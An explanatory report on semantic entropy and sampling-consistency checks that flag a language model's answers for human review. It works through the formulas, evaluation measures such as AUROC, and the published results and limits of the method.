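# Semantic Entropy and Sampling Consistency as Flags for Human Review of AI Answers

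## Why would disagreement between a model's answers suggest an error?

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, may give different answers to the same question. Often only the wording changes, but if the question has one right answer and the responses differ in meaning, at least one of them must be wrong. Sampling-consistency checks therefore put the question to the model several times, compare the answers, and flag the question for human review if they differ in meaning. The best-known check uses semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). The main weakness of all these checks is that they can't detect an error if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

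### How a model draws an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial for readers without a machine-learning background, describes the steps. The model takes in the question and whatever it has already written, and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The decoder, the part of the software that picks the next token, then draws one at random, choosing likelier tokens more often. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

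So two runs can start from identical probabilities and still produce different answers, because they draw different tokens. An early difference also affects the rest of the answer. Once one run has written "She was born in March", every later token depends on March. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of just 20 tokens. Most are gibberish with almost no chance of appearing, but enough sensible ones remain that two sentence-length answers can easily differ in wording while saying the same thing.

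Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draws are. If a candidate token has score z, the decoder gives it a probability proportional to exp(z / T), where T is the temperature. Suppose three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5, the top candidate rises to 87% and the bottom one falls to 2%; at temperature 2, they are at 51% and 19%. The candidates stay in the same order at every temperature. Temperature changes how readily the decoder picks less likely tokens but not what the model has learned, as *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) explains in its account of decoding.

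At temperature 0 the decoder always takes the top-scoring token, which in theory makes the answer the same every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that commercial model services still vary at that setting. Hydari and Iqbal list likely causes, including how a server batches requests and small numerical differences between its routines. This leftover variation is no substitute for deliberate sampling. The check needs to distinguish a model that gives its top choice a 51% probability from one that gives it 99%, and at temperature 0 the two look equally steady. Farquhar and colleagues therefore drew their samples at temperature 1. They drew one more answer at temperature 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt, and graded that one.

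### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

A hallucination is a fluent model output that is false or unsupported. The word is now used for nearly every kind of error, and Farquhar and colleagues object to this because the causes differ. They give the example of a model asked for the target of Sotorasib, a cancer drug that acts on a mutant form of the KRAS protein known as G12C. Given the same instructions each time, the model sometimes answered G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutation. Only the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, had changed.

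The wrong answer in this case is an arbitrary error, one that changes from sample to sample. The *Nature* paper calls this "confabulation", but authors use that word inconsistently, so this report uses "arbitrary error" from here on. A repeated error has the same meaning in every sample. According to Farquhar and colleagues, such an error can arise because the training data contain a common misconception, because training rewarded the model for a falsehood, or because the model's reasoning fails systematically. A reader who sees only one answer cannot tell the two types apart. An answer of "G12D" could come from a model that gives it half the time or from one that gives it every time.

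### Why a missing fact scatters the answers

For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

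Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with the first stage of training, in which a model learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. No pattern connects people's names to their birthdays, so a model can only learn a birthday from text that states it, and it has little to learn from if the date appears once or never. They derive from this that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after this stage. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Guessing can therefore only help the score, and developers who tune models to do well on those benchmarks end up with models that guess.

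A model in this position has learned what a birthday looks like but not this particular one, so its probability spreads over many dates. If it spread evenly over all 365, the chance of three samples landing on the same date would be about 1 in 133,000. Agreement would then be strong evidence that something in the model's training favours that date. The date could still be wrong, because the model could have learned a false date from a much-copied web page or a habit of filling gaps with 1 January.

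The inference also weakens when a question has few possible answers. If a model guesses at random on a yes-or-no question, three sampled answers will all match a quarter of the time. With ten samples, the chance falls to 1 in 512, which is one reason to draw more than a few.

Agreement between a model's answers shows that an answer is stable but doesn't prove that it is true. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee factuality, because it doesn't help when a model's outputs are systematically bad. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the same Oxford research group, says that a user who sees low semantic entropy can be "moderately confident" of having ruled out a careless error.

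Disagreement is evidence that a model is unreliable on a question, more than evidence that any particular answer is wrong. When a model alternates between G12C and G12D, some of its answers are right, and the one the user sees may be among them. The most common answer can be wrong, too. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and across ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1. A majority vote over those samples would have picked a wrong answer, whereas a check for disagreement would have flagged the question for human review.

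### Putting a number on the scatter

Entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. For each possible outcome, multiply its probability p by the natural logarithm of p; then add up the results and reverse the sign:

H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose ten samples on the Sotorasib question split evenly between G12C and G12D. Each answer has a probability of 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69, the highest possible value with two answers. A nine-to-one split gives 0.33. If all ten samples agree, the entropy is zero. More answers allow higher values, so ten samples split evenly among five answers give 1.61.

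The formula does not account for whether an answer is correct. Nine samples of G12C and one of G12D score 0.33, and so do nine of G12D and one of G12C, although the model is mostly right in one case and mostly wrong in the other. The formula also does not define what counts as an outcome. If "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as two outcomes, a model that alternates between them will look unsure of the capital of France, even though it always names the same city. Semantic entropy is designed to solve this problem by computing the entropy over meanings.

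### Choosing which answers a person should check

Such a score is useful because people cannot check every answer. If a service gives 10,000 answers a day and each takes three minutes to check, reviewing them all would take 500 hours a day. Checking a random tenth would find only about a tenth of the errors, so reviewers need a way to pick out the answers most likely to be wrong.

Models could do part of this themselves by declining to answer when they don't know a fact, but some leading models still guess often. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, tests this with questions of factual recall. In November 2026, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting. The firm's benchmark page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines this rate as the share of wrong answers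 among all responses that were not correct. So of every 100 questions that GPT-6.2 Astra failed to get right, it answered 59 wrongly and declined or partially answered the other 41. The rate varies widely between models. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. The rate doesn't measure whether a wrong answer would change on a second try, so it can't be used to work out how many of these guesses a consistency check would find.

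A small invented example is enough to define a few standard measures of how well a check selects answers. In it, a model has answered ten questions, A to J. For each question, software has drawn ten samples, grouped them by meaning and computed the entropy.

| Answer | How the ten samples split | Entropy | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.61 | Wrong |
| B | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | Wrong |
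| C | 6, 2, 2 | 0.95 | Right |
| D | 5, 5 | 0.69 | Wrong |
| E | 7, 3 | 0.61 | Right |
| F | 9, 1 | 0.33 | Right |
| G | 10 | 0 | Right |
| H | 10 | 0 | Right |
| I | 10 | 0 | Right |
| J | 10 | 0 | Wrong |

Six answers are right and four are wrong. J is a repeated error.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. An uninformative score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Here, the wrong answer has the higher entropy in 17 of the 24 possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer. J ties with G, H and I, which adds 1.5, so the AUROC is 18.5/24, or 0.77. Without J it would be 0.94, so this one repeated error accounts for most of the shortfall from 1.

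Someone has to pick a threshold for review. Suppose reviewers read every answer with an entropy above 0.65, which means A, B, C and D. Coverage, the share of answers that go through without review, is then 60%. Rejection accuracy, the accuracy of those remaining answers, is 83% (five of six), up from 60% for the full set. The false-positive rate, the share of right answers that the check wrongly flags, is 17% (one in six), because C is the only right answer flagged. The reviewers find three errors in the four answers they read, compared with an average of 1.6 in four answers picked at random.

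A stricter rule does worse on this set. If reviewers take every answer with any disagreement, they read six answers, coverage drops to 40%, and the false-positive rate rises to 50%. They find no further errors, because the only one left is J, which has no disagreement and so won't be flagged at any threshold above zero. The accuracy of the unreviewed answers falls to 75%.

Farquhar and colleagues summarize rejection accuracy over all possible cut-offs as the area under the rejection accuracy curve, or AURAC. For the ten answers, it is the average of the accuracies with ten answers left, then nine, and so on down to one, which is 0.74 if tied answers are discarded in random order. Discarding all answers at random would give 0.60, the model's plain accuracy. Even a perfect ranking, with all four wrong answers at the top, would reach only 0.89, because the early cut-offs still include errors.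 AURAC therefore depends on the quality of both the model and the check, so a stronger model may have a higher AURAC even if the check is no better. AUROC is less sensitive to the model's accuracy, but it averages over every threshold, while a review team has to use a single one.

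## How is semantic entropy computed?

To compute semantic entropy, software draws several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and takes the entropy over the groups. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the method. The same three researchers, with Jannik Kossen, revised the formula for the 2024 *Nature* paper.

### Why the software groups answers by meaning

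Counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outcomes can greatly inflate the score. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over exact wordings but only 0.33 over meanings, because the two Paris answers count as one meaning with probability 0.9.

Longer answers make the problem worse because there are more ways to phrase them. If ten samples have ten different wordings, all equally likely, the entropy over wordings is ln 10, or about 2.303, the highest possible value for ten samples. It is the same whether the answers name one city or ten. A review team that sorted its queue by this entropy would spend much of its time on well-known facts that the model had phrased in many ways.

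### Drawing the answers

In the *Nature* experiments on short answers, Farquhar and colleagues asked each model for "a single brief but complete sentence" and sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1. They also used two common filters that remove unlikely tokens before the decoder picks the next one. Top-K sampling (K = 50) keeps only the 50 most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, set to 0.9, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. Without such filters, the decoder occasionally picks a very unlikely token that spoils the rest of the sentence.

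Farquhar and colleagues report that the method is not particularly sensitive to these details, though temperature may need some care. In their 2023 experiments, Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5. Higher temperatures produced more varied samples, which helps reveal the different answers a model might give, but the samples were also less accurate.

The entropy calculation for short answers doesn't use the extra low-temperature answer that the researchers graded. The score would be the same whether that answer matched nine of the ten samples or only one.

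### Testing whether two answers mean the same thing

The software decides whether two answers share a meaning by testing for entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" entails "The Eiffel Tower is in France", but not the reverse, since a tower in France could be in Lyon. Two answers count as equivalent only if each entails the other, which Farquhar and colleagues call bidirectional entailment. With a one-way test, "in Paris" and "in Lyon" could both be grouped with "in France", and the software would miss the disagreement between them.

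The test also has to take the question into account. "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers "What is the capital of France?", but on its own it isn't a statement and can't entail anything. Likewise, "Yes" and "She resigned in May" mean the same thing if the question was whether she resigned in May, but are otherwise unrelated.

Farquhar and colleagues tried two kinds of model for this step. One is a general-purpose language model such as GPT-3.5. The software gives it the question and both answers, instructs it to classify whether the first answer entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, and then repeats the test in the opposite direction. The other is DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained specifically to classify pairs of sentences in this way. For DeBERTa, the software attaches the question to each answer and submits the two combined texts.

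They chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because its results agreed well with the judgments of human raters. For their experiment on biographies, where the answers were only a few words long, they used DeBERTa. Because DeBERTa tended to miss some real matches, they applied a looser rule that counted two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

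The judge can also be the model that wrote the answers. In *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each answer questions about medical images and judge entailment between its own answers.

### Building the clusters

The software goes through the list of answers once and sorts them into clusters by meaning. For example, if a question asks what year a bridge opened, the first sample might be "It opened in 1931", which starts the first cluster. The software tests the second sample, "The bridge opened in 1931", against the first in both directions. The second sample passes and joins that cluster. The third, "It opened in 1932", fails the test and starts a second cluster.

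The software compares each later sample with one representative of each existing cluster, normally the first answer placed in it. If the two entail each other, the sample joins that cluster. If the sample matches none of the representatives, it starts a new cluster. Researchers call this procedure greedy because it never revises an earlier decision.

One representative is enough in principle because sameness of meaning is transitive: if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. An imperfect judge can break this rule, and Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters may then depend on the order of comparison.

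Suppose that after ten samples, six say 1931, three say 1932 and one says 1937.

### The discrete version

The simplest way to turn these clusters into a score is to count. If nᵢ of the M samples are in cluster Cᵢ, the estimated probability of that meaning is its share of the samples:

P(Cᵢ) = nᵢ / M

The score is then the entropy of the shares:

SE = −Σ P(Cᵢ) ln P(Cᵢ)

For the bridge, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The three terms are 0.6 × 0.511 = 0.307, 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.361 and 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230, which add up to 0.898 nats. The nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. With base-10 logarithms, the entropy of the same samples is 0.390.

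This method, called discrete semantic entropy, needs only the text of the answers, so it works with commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues used it in their biography experiment because GPT-4 did not provide those probabilities at the time. Wienholt and colleagues chose it because it treats the model as a black box.

One limitation of counting is that it gives a probability of zero to any meaning that doesn't appear among the samples. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found that the discrete score is too low on average at typical sample sizes. According to *SENECA* (2026), a paper on estimating entropy from few samples, methods of this kind usually use only about ten samples.

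The other limitation appears when nearly every answer forms its own cluster. Ten clusters of one always score 2.303, the maximum for ten answers, however similar the answers are. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) showed in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* that longer answers make this more likely. For Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, they found a rank correlation of 0.83 between average answer length and the number of clusters. Questions that reach the maximum are tied, so the score can't rank them for review.

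### Weighting answers by their probability

When token probabilities are available, the software can also use how likely each answer was. This is the main version in the *Nature* paper. Let x be the question and s an answer made up of N tokens, s₁ to s_N. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it:

P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × … × P(s_N | s₁ … s_N₋₁, x)

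Suppose the model wrote "It opened in 1931" with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.36 for the four words, counting each word as one token. The product is 0.13. Farquhar and colleagues then apply length normalisation, which replaces the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities with their average:

P̄(s | x) = exp[(1/N) × Σ ln P(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x)]

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Here it is 0.60, since 0.60 multiplied by itself four times gives the same 0.13.

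Next, the software adds up the normalised values of all the answers in each cluster:

P(c | x) = Σ P̄(s | x), over the answers s in cluster c

These totals aren't yet proper probabilities. Two answers with values of 0.7 and 0.6 already add up to more than 1. So the software divides each cluster's total by the total for all clusters, which makes the shares add up to 1, and takes the entropy as before:

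P(Cᵢ | x) = P(cᵢ | x) / Σ P(c | x)

SE(x) ≈ −Σ P(Cᵢ | x) ln P(Cᵢ | x)

The result is an approximation because it covers only the meanings that turned up in the samples.

The table below applies this to the bridge, with invented probabilities for the ten answers.

| Year given | Samples | Share by counting | Length-normalised probability of each answer | Total | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
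| 1931 | 6 | 0.600 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 | 3.60 | 0.750 |
| 1932 | 3 | 0.300 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.219 |
| 1937 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.031 |

The weighted score is 0.657 nats, compared with 0.898 from counting. It is lower because the model assigned higher probability to the 1931 answers, which increases their share. Weighting can also raise the score. If each 1931 answer had an unusual wording and a value of 0.3, each 1932 answer had 0.5 and the 1937 answer had 0.7, the shares would be 0.45, 0.375 and 0.175, and the score would rise to 1.03.

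The weighted version isn't necessarily closer to the true entropy, even though it uses more information. McCabe and colleagues sum over every sampled answer, so a wording counts again each time it appears. If a model has only two possible answers, each a single token, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the true entropy is 0.325. If nine samples give the first answer and one gives the second, counting also gives 0.325. The weighted totals are 9 × 0.9 and 1 × 0.1, so the first answer's share becomes 98.8% and the score drops to 0.066. This happens because the more likely answer appears more often and also carries more weight each time.

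Counting each distinct wording only once would fix this example. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) proposes an estimator that does this. It treats the total probability of the distinct wordings sampled for a meaning as the minimum probability of that meaning, because the samples may have missed other wordings.

The distortion may matter little for choosing which answers to review, since scores that are all too low can still rank questions usefully. Ciosek and colleagues compared the existing versions on three models and four datasets. With five samples per question, the discrete version and the weighted, length-normalised version had AUROCs within 0.012 of each other in all twelve combinations. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two performed similarly.

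### Is length normalisation justified?

Length normalisation is meant to correct for long answers having low probabilities simply because they are long. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.51 and a ten-token answer has 0.11. Without normalisation, the short answer would carry almost five times the weight of the long one, even if both gave the same year. After normalisation, both have a value of 0.8.

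But the geometric mean weights every token equally, and most tokens in a sentence give little indication of whether the model can recall the fact. In "It opened in 1931", the year had a probability of 0.36. If the model adds six predictable words about the bridge, each with a probability of 0.95, the normalised value rises from 0.60 to 0.79, although the year's probability is still 0.36. Kuhn and colleagues concede a related point, that semantic entropy still gives too much weight to tokens other than the key words.

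Farquhar and colleagues say that length normalisation has had some success in experiments but has "little theoretical justification in the literature". They interpret it as an assumption that a model's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on the length of its answer. Kuhn and colleagues had pointed out that this assumption sometimes fails, for example when a question calls for a short answer and a long reply may indicate that the model is unsure. In their experiments, normalisation had a large effect on CoQA, which has conversational questions with both short and long answers, and no effect on TriviaQA, where answers are very short.

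The results from Ciosek and colleagues are also inconclusive. The weighted version had a higher average AUROC without normalisation in ten of the twelve combinations when they drew two samples per question, but with normalisation in eleven when they drew five. Many of the gaps were small, and they concluded that it was difficult to say which was better. Normalisation is still used, however. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) adopts both the 2024 estimator and the averaging of log-probabilities.

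### What changed after 2023

The 2023 paper used the same three stages but a different final formula. With |C| standing for the number of clusters, it was:

SE(x) ≈ −(1/|C|) × Σ ln P(Cᵢ | x)

This is a plain average over clusters, so a meaning that turned up once gets the same weight as one that turned up six times. For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it gives 1.339, which is above the maximum possible entropy for three outcomes, ln 3 or 1.099. The excess comes from the rare answer, 1937, which contributes 57% of the total here, compared with 26% under the 2024 formula.

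Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, explain the error in the 2023 formula. A language model draws wordings, which are grouped into clusters by meaning, and the formula takes a plain average that counts each cluster once. This would be valid if each term came from a random draw of a meaning, because likely meanings would then appear more often. Aichberger and colleagues instead estimate each cluster's probability first and weight its term by that probability, as the 2024 formula does. They report that this predicts errors better than the 2023 version.

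In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that the new formula gave much better results, but they add that the old one should have the same expected value. That is true of an average over samples, but not of the average over clusters in the 2023 paper. For the bridge, the average over samples is 0.898, from six terms of 0.511, three of 1.204 and one of 2.303.

The 2024 paper also introduced the discrete version, general-purpose models as entailment judges, and full-sentence answers. The researchers fixed bugs in how their code handled tokens, which they say had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been. Comparing AUROC figures from the two papers therefore doesn't show how much the new formula alone improved the method.

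### Why thresholds don't carry over

The size of the score depends on the base of the logarithm, so a team can't reuse another study's threshold without matching the base or converting the threshold. Wienholt and colleagues used base 10 and tested thresholds of 0.6 and 0.3. The bridge question scores 0.390 in base 10, so it would pass at 0.6. In nats, the same entropy is 0.898, so a team that kept the 0.6 threshold would send the question for review. Multiplying a base-10 threshold by 2.303 converts it to nats, so 0.6 becomes 1.38 and 0.3 becomes 0.69.

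The score also depends on the number of samples. The next table gives the discrete score when one sample disagrees with all the others, and the highest possible score, which occurs when every sample has a different meaning.

| Samples | One disagrees (nats) | One disagrees (base 10) | Maximum (nats) | Maximum (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.217 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| 10 | 0.325 | 0.141 | 2.303 | 1.000 |
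| 15 | 0.245 | 0.106 | 2.708 | 1.176 |

With a threshold of 0.4 nats, one dissenting answer out of five triggers a review, but one out of ten does not. Dividing each score by the maximum for its sample size doesn't remove the difference, because one dissenting answer produces a score that is 31% of the maximum with five samples and 14% with ten.

Wienholt and colleagues drew 15 samples and set their thresholds at a half and a quarter of the maximum. The lower threshold, 0.3, still allows considerable disagreement. If nine of the 15 answers give one diagnosis and six give another, the score is 0.292 and the question passes. An eight-to-seven split scores 0.3001 and just fails.

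## What did the 2024 Nature study find for short answers?

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on sentence-length answers from six language models to questions from five datasets. Its average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset was 0.790, while the three comparison methods averaged about 0.69 or 0.70. This is good evidence that grouping answers by meaning helps find errors. There is weaker evidence for the researchers' inferences that arbitrary errors were a principal type of error in these models and that 0.790 understates how well semantic entropy detects such errors.

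### Questions, models and grading

The datasets cover trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge from Wikipedia (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), questions people typed into Google (NQ-Open) and elementary-school arithmetic word problems (SVAMP). The researchers drew 400 test questions at random from each dataset, plus 400 training questions for the methods that need them.

The six models date from 2023: LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The University of Oxford's press release *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* mistakenly lists GPT-4 among the six models. GPT-4 wrote the biographies in a separate experiment on longer text.

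Some of the datasets include passages that contain the answers. Farquhar and colleagues withheld these passages because the models made too few errors to study when given them. They also chose the first version of SQuAD because the second adds unanswerable questions written to induce mistakes, which they did not consider arbitrary errors. Both choices affect what the results can show about the mix of errors.

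To grade an answer, the researchers gave GPT-4 the question, the dataset's reference answer and the model's low-temperature answer, and asked whether the two answers meant the same. A simpler rule based on shared words would have failed because a full sentence overlaps too little with a reference answer of one or two words. The researchers checked the automatic grades against human judgement and found that GPT-4 gave the best results.

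One example in the study is a BioASQ question about the function of the protein STARD10, which transports lipids. LLaMA 2 70B's graded answer was that the protein regulates mTOR, a cell-growth pathway. In further samples, the model linked the protein to the cell's internal skeleton, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and the breakdown of fats. The graded answer was wrong and the samples disagreed, so semantic entropy correctly flagged the question.

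### The three methods used for comparison

Naive entropy uses the same kind of samples but skips the grouping step. It is the entropy over exact wordings, with length-normalised probabilities. Comparing it with semantic entropy therefore shows how much the grouping adds.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced P(True), a method in which a model judges its own answer. In their example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The prompt lists the model's own samples as "brainstormed ideas": James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington. It then gives one of them, James Monroe, as the proposed answer, with the options (A) true and (B) false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "true". Kadavath and colleagues found that models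 judged an answer more accurately after seeing several of their own samples, and that larger models did better. They also found that models tend to overestimate how plausible their own samples are.

Farquhar and colleagues listed all the sampled answers in the prompt and asked about the most probable one. They began the prompt with up to 20 solved examples, each with the correct verdict, and used fewer when the prompt became too long.

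The third method is a classifier trained on hidden states, which the *Nature* paper calls embedding regression. A hidden state is a list of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to the final hidden state for each training question to predict whether the model had answered correctly. Kadavath and colleagues had trained the language model itself to make this prediction, in a more elaborate version called P(IK), for "I know". After training on trivia, their predictor could help to separate the arithmetic and coding questions that the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities on these new tasks were often badly off.

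Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested their classifier in two ways. They first trained it on questions from the same dataset as the test questions, and then on questions from one of the other four datasets. The second test is closer to real use, because a company can't know in advance everything its users will ask.

### The results

| Method | Correct answers needed in advance | Average AUROC |
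|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | None | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Up to 20, in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | None | 0.691 |
| Hidden-state classifier | 400, for training | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy also had the highest average AURAC. Its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the three model families and across sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The hidden-state classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

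The researchers gave no error bars for these averages, and argued that consistency across datasets is a better guide to reliability. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the gaps. If a model gets half of 400 questions wrong, an AUROC of 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.02 by a standard formula. The smallest gap in the table is 0.09, averaged over 30 combinations.

Semantic entropy's lead over naive entropy is the clearest finding, because the methods differ mainly in that semantic entropy groups answers by meaning. Its lead over P(True) is harder to interpret. Farquhar and colleagues take it as a sign that models contain more information about their likely errors than direct questioning brings out. But they also report that P(True) seemed to improve with model size and might become more competitive with very capable models. The largest model in the short-answer tests had 70 billion parameters,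 so the ranking may not hold for larger ones.

The hidden-state classifier's weak score may partly reflect its training. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and 400 examples are few for learning which of them matter. Performance also depends on what the classifier is trained to predict. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) found that similar classifiers worked better on unfamiliar questions when trained to predict a question's semantic entropy instead of whether the answer was right.

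### What 0.79 means for a reviewer

When one wrong answer and one right answer are picked at random, the wrong one has the higher semantic entropy about 79% of the time. TIME described this roughly as classifying 79% of answers correctly, which is a different measure. The figure is an AUROC, which doesn't involve a threshold, so you can't tell from it alone how many answers a check would flag or how many of the flags would be right.

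In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong, and a review team sets the check's threshold so that it flags one in five of the right answers. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.79 means the check also flags about 62% of the wrong ones. The team would read 325 answers and find 185 errors. It would find about 152 if it picked 325 answers by naive entropy, and about 98 if it picked them at random.

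The other 115 errors would reach users. Accuracy among the unreviewed answers would be 83%, compared with 70% for the full set. These counts are only a rough guide, because many answers tie at zero entropy and real scores therefore don't follow bell curves.

The workload also depends on how common errors are, which AUROC does not measure. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same threshold would send 221 answers to the team. Only 31 of them would contain errors, so about six out of seven checks would be of correct answers.

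### The 2023 experiments

Kuhn and colleagues had first tested semantic entropy in a 2023 paper for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They used Meta's OPT models in sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They took about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA, and supplied passages only for CoQA. They counted an answer as right if it shared a long enough sequence of words with the reference answer.

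With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, while length-normalised naive entropy had 0.80 and 0.75. These gaps of 0.03 and 0.02 are much smaller than the 0.10 gap in the *Nature* study. One likely reason is that TriviaQA answers in 2023 were only a few words long, which left little room for the rewording that distorts naive entropy.

Kuhn and colleagues also tried counting the clusters. On TriviaQA, the ten samples fell into 3.89 clusters on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. The count alone had an AUROC of 0.79, not far below semantic entropy. On CoQA, the averages were 1.77 and 1.27, and its AUROC was only 0.66.

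Farquhar and colleagues later fixed token-handling bugs that had affected the 2023 figures, but didn't say how much the bugs had affected each method, so those figures also don't reliably show how much semantic entropy outperformed the other methods.

### Were most of the errors arbitrary?

Farquhar and colleagues argue that a hidden-state classifier can learn to detect errors of any kind, while semantic entropy can detect only errors that vary between samples. Since semantic entropy still performed better, they infer that these arbitrary errors were "a principal category of errors". This argument depends on the classifier working well. If it had too few training examples, it could have performed worse even if most errors were repeated across samples.

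The AUROC itself provides a better test. A wrong answer whose samples all agree can at best tie with a right answer, which earns half a point. A wrong answer whose samples disagree can earn at most a full point in each comparison. If w is the share of wrong answers with any disagreement, then:

AUROC ≤ w + (1 − w)/2, so w ≥ 2 × AUROC − 1

An AUROC of 0.79 implies that, on average, the samples disagreed on at least 58% of the questions that the models got wrong, and all ten samples agreed on at most 42%.

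This partly supports the researchers' claim, but disagreement doesn't prove that an error was arbitrary. Samples count as disagreeing even if nine give the same wrong answer and one gives another, or if the software puts two phrasings of the same answer in different clusters. Farquhar told TIME that the share of arbitrary errors is hard to quantify but likely to be large, because a method that finds only these errors "makes a big dent on overall correctness".

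The share also depends on the test conditions. The researchers withheld the passages, so the models had to rely on memory, and gaps in memory are a likely source of varying answers. The 2023 results on CoQA, where the model could read the passage, suggest a different mix. Wrong answers there had an average of 1.77 clusters. Any disagreement produces at least two clusters, so the ten samples disagreed for at most 77% of the wrong answers and all had the same meaning for at least 23%. Some of that 23% may have been right answers that the word-overlap rule marked as wrong, since the rule matched human grades for only 89% of the CoQA answers that Kuhn and colleagues checked. Even so, a company whose model answers from supplied documents may find that its errors vary less often than those in the *Nature* study.

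### Is 0.79 a lower bound?

Farquhar and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors, because the tests also included errors that the method isn't suited to finding. The overall AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROCs for arbitrary errors and for all other errors. For example, if 20% of the errors were repeated and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.40 on those, its AUROC on the remaining errors would have to be 0.89 to give an overall 0.79.

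The reasoning works if the other errors have lower entropy than the arbitrary ones. This is true of errors that repeat in every sample, but the *Nature* paper describes arbitrary errors in two ways that don't always coincide. It defines them as errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, but later describes the errors that the method detects as those caused by a lack of knowledge. A model with a faulty method for solving word problems might produce a different wrong number each time, and semantic entropy would flag those answers even though the cause was bad reasoning.

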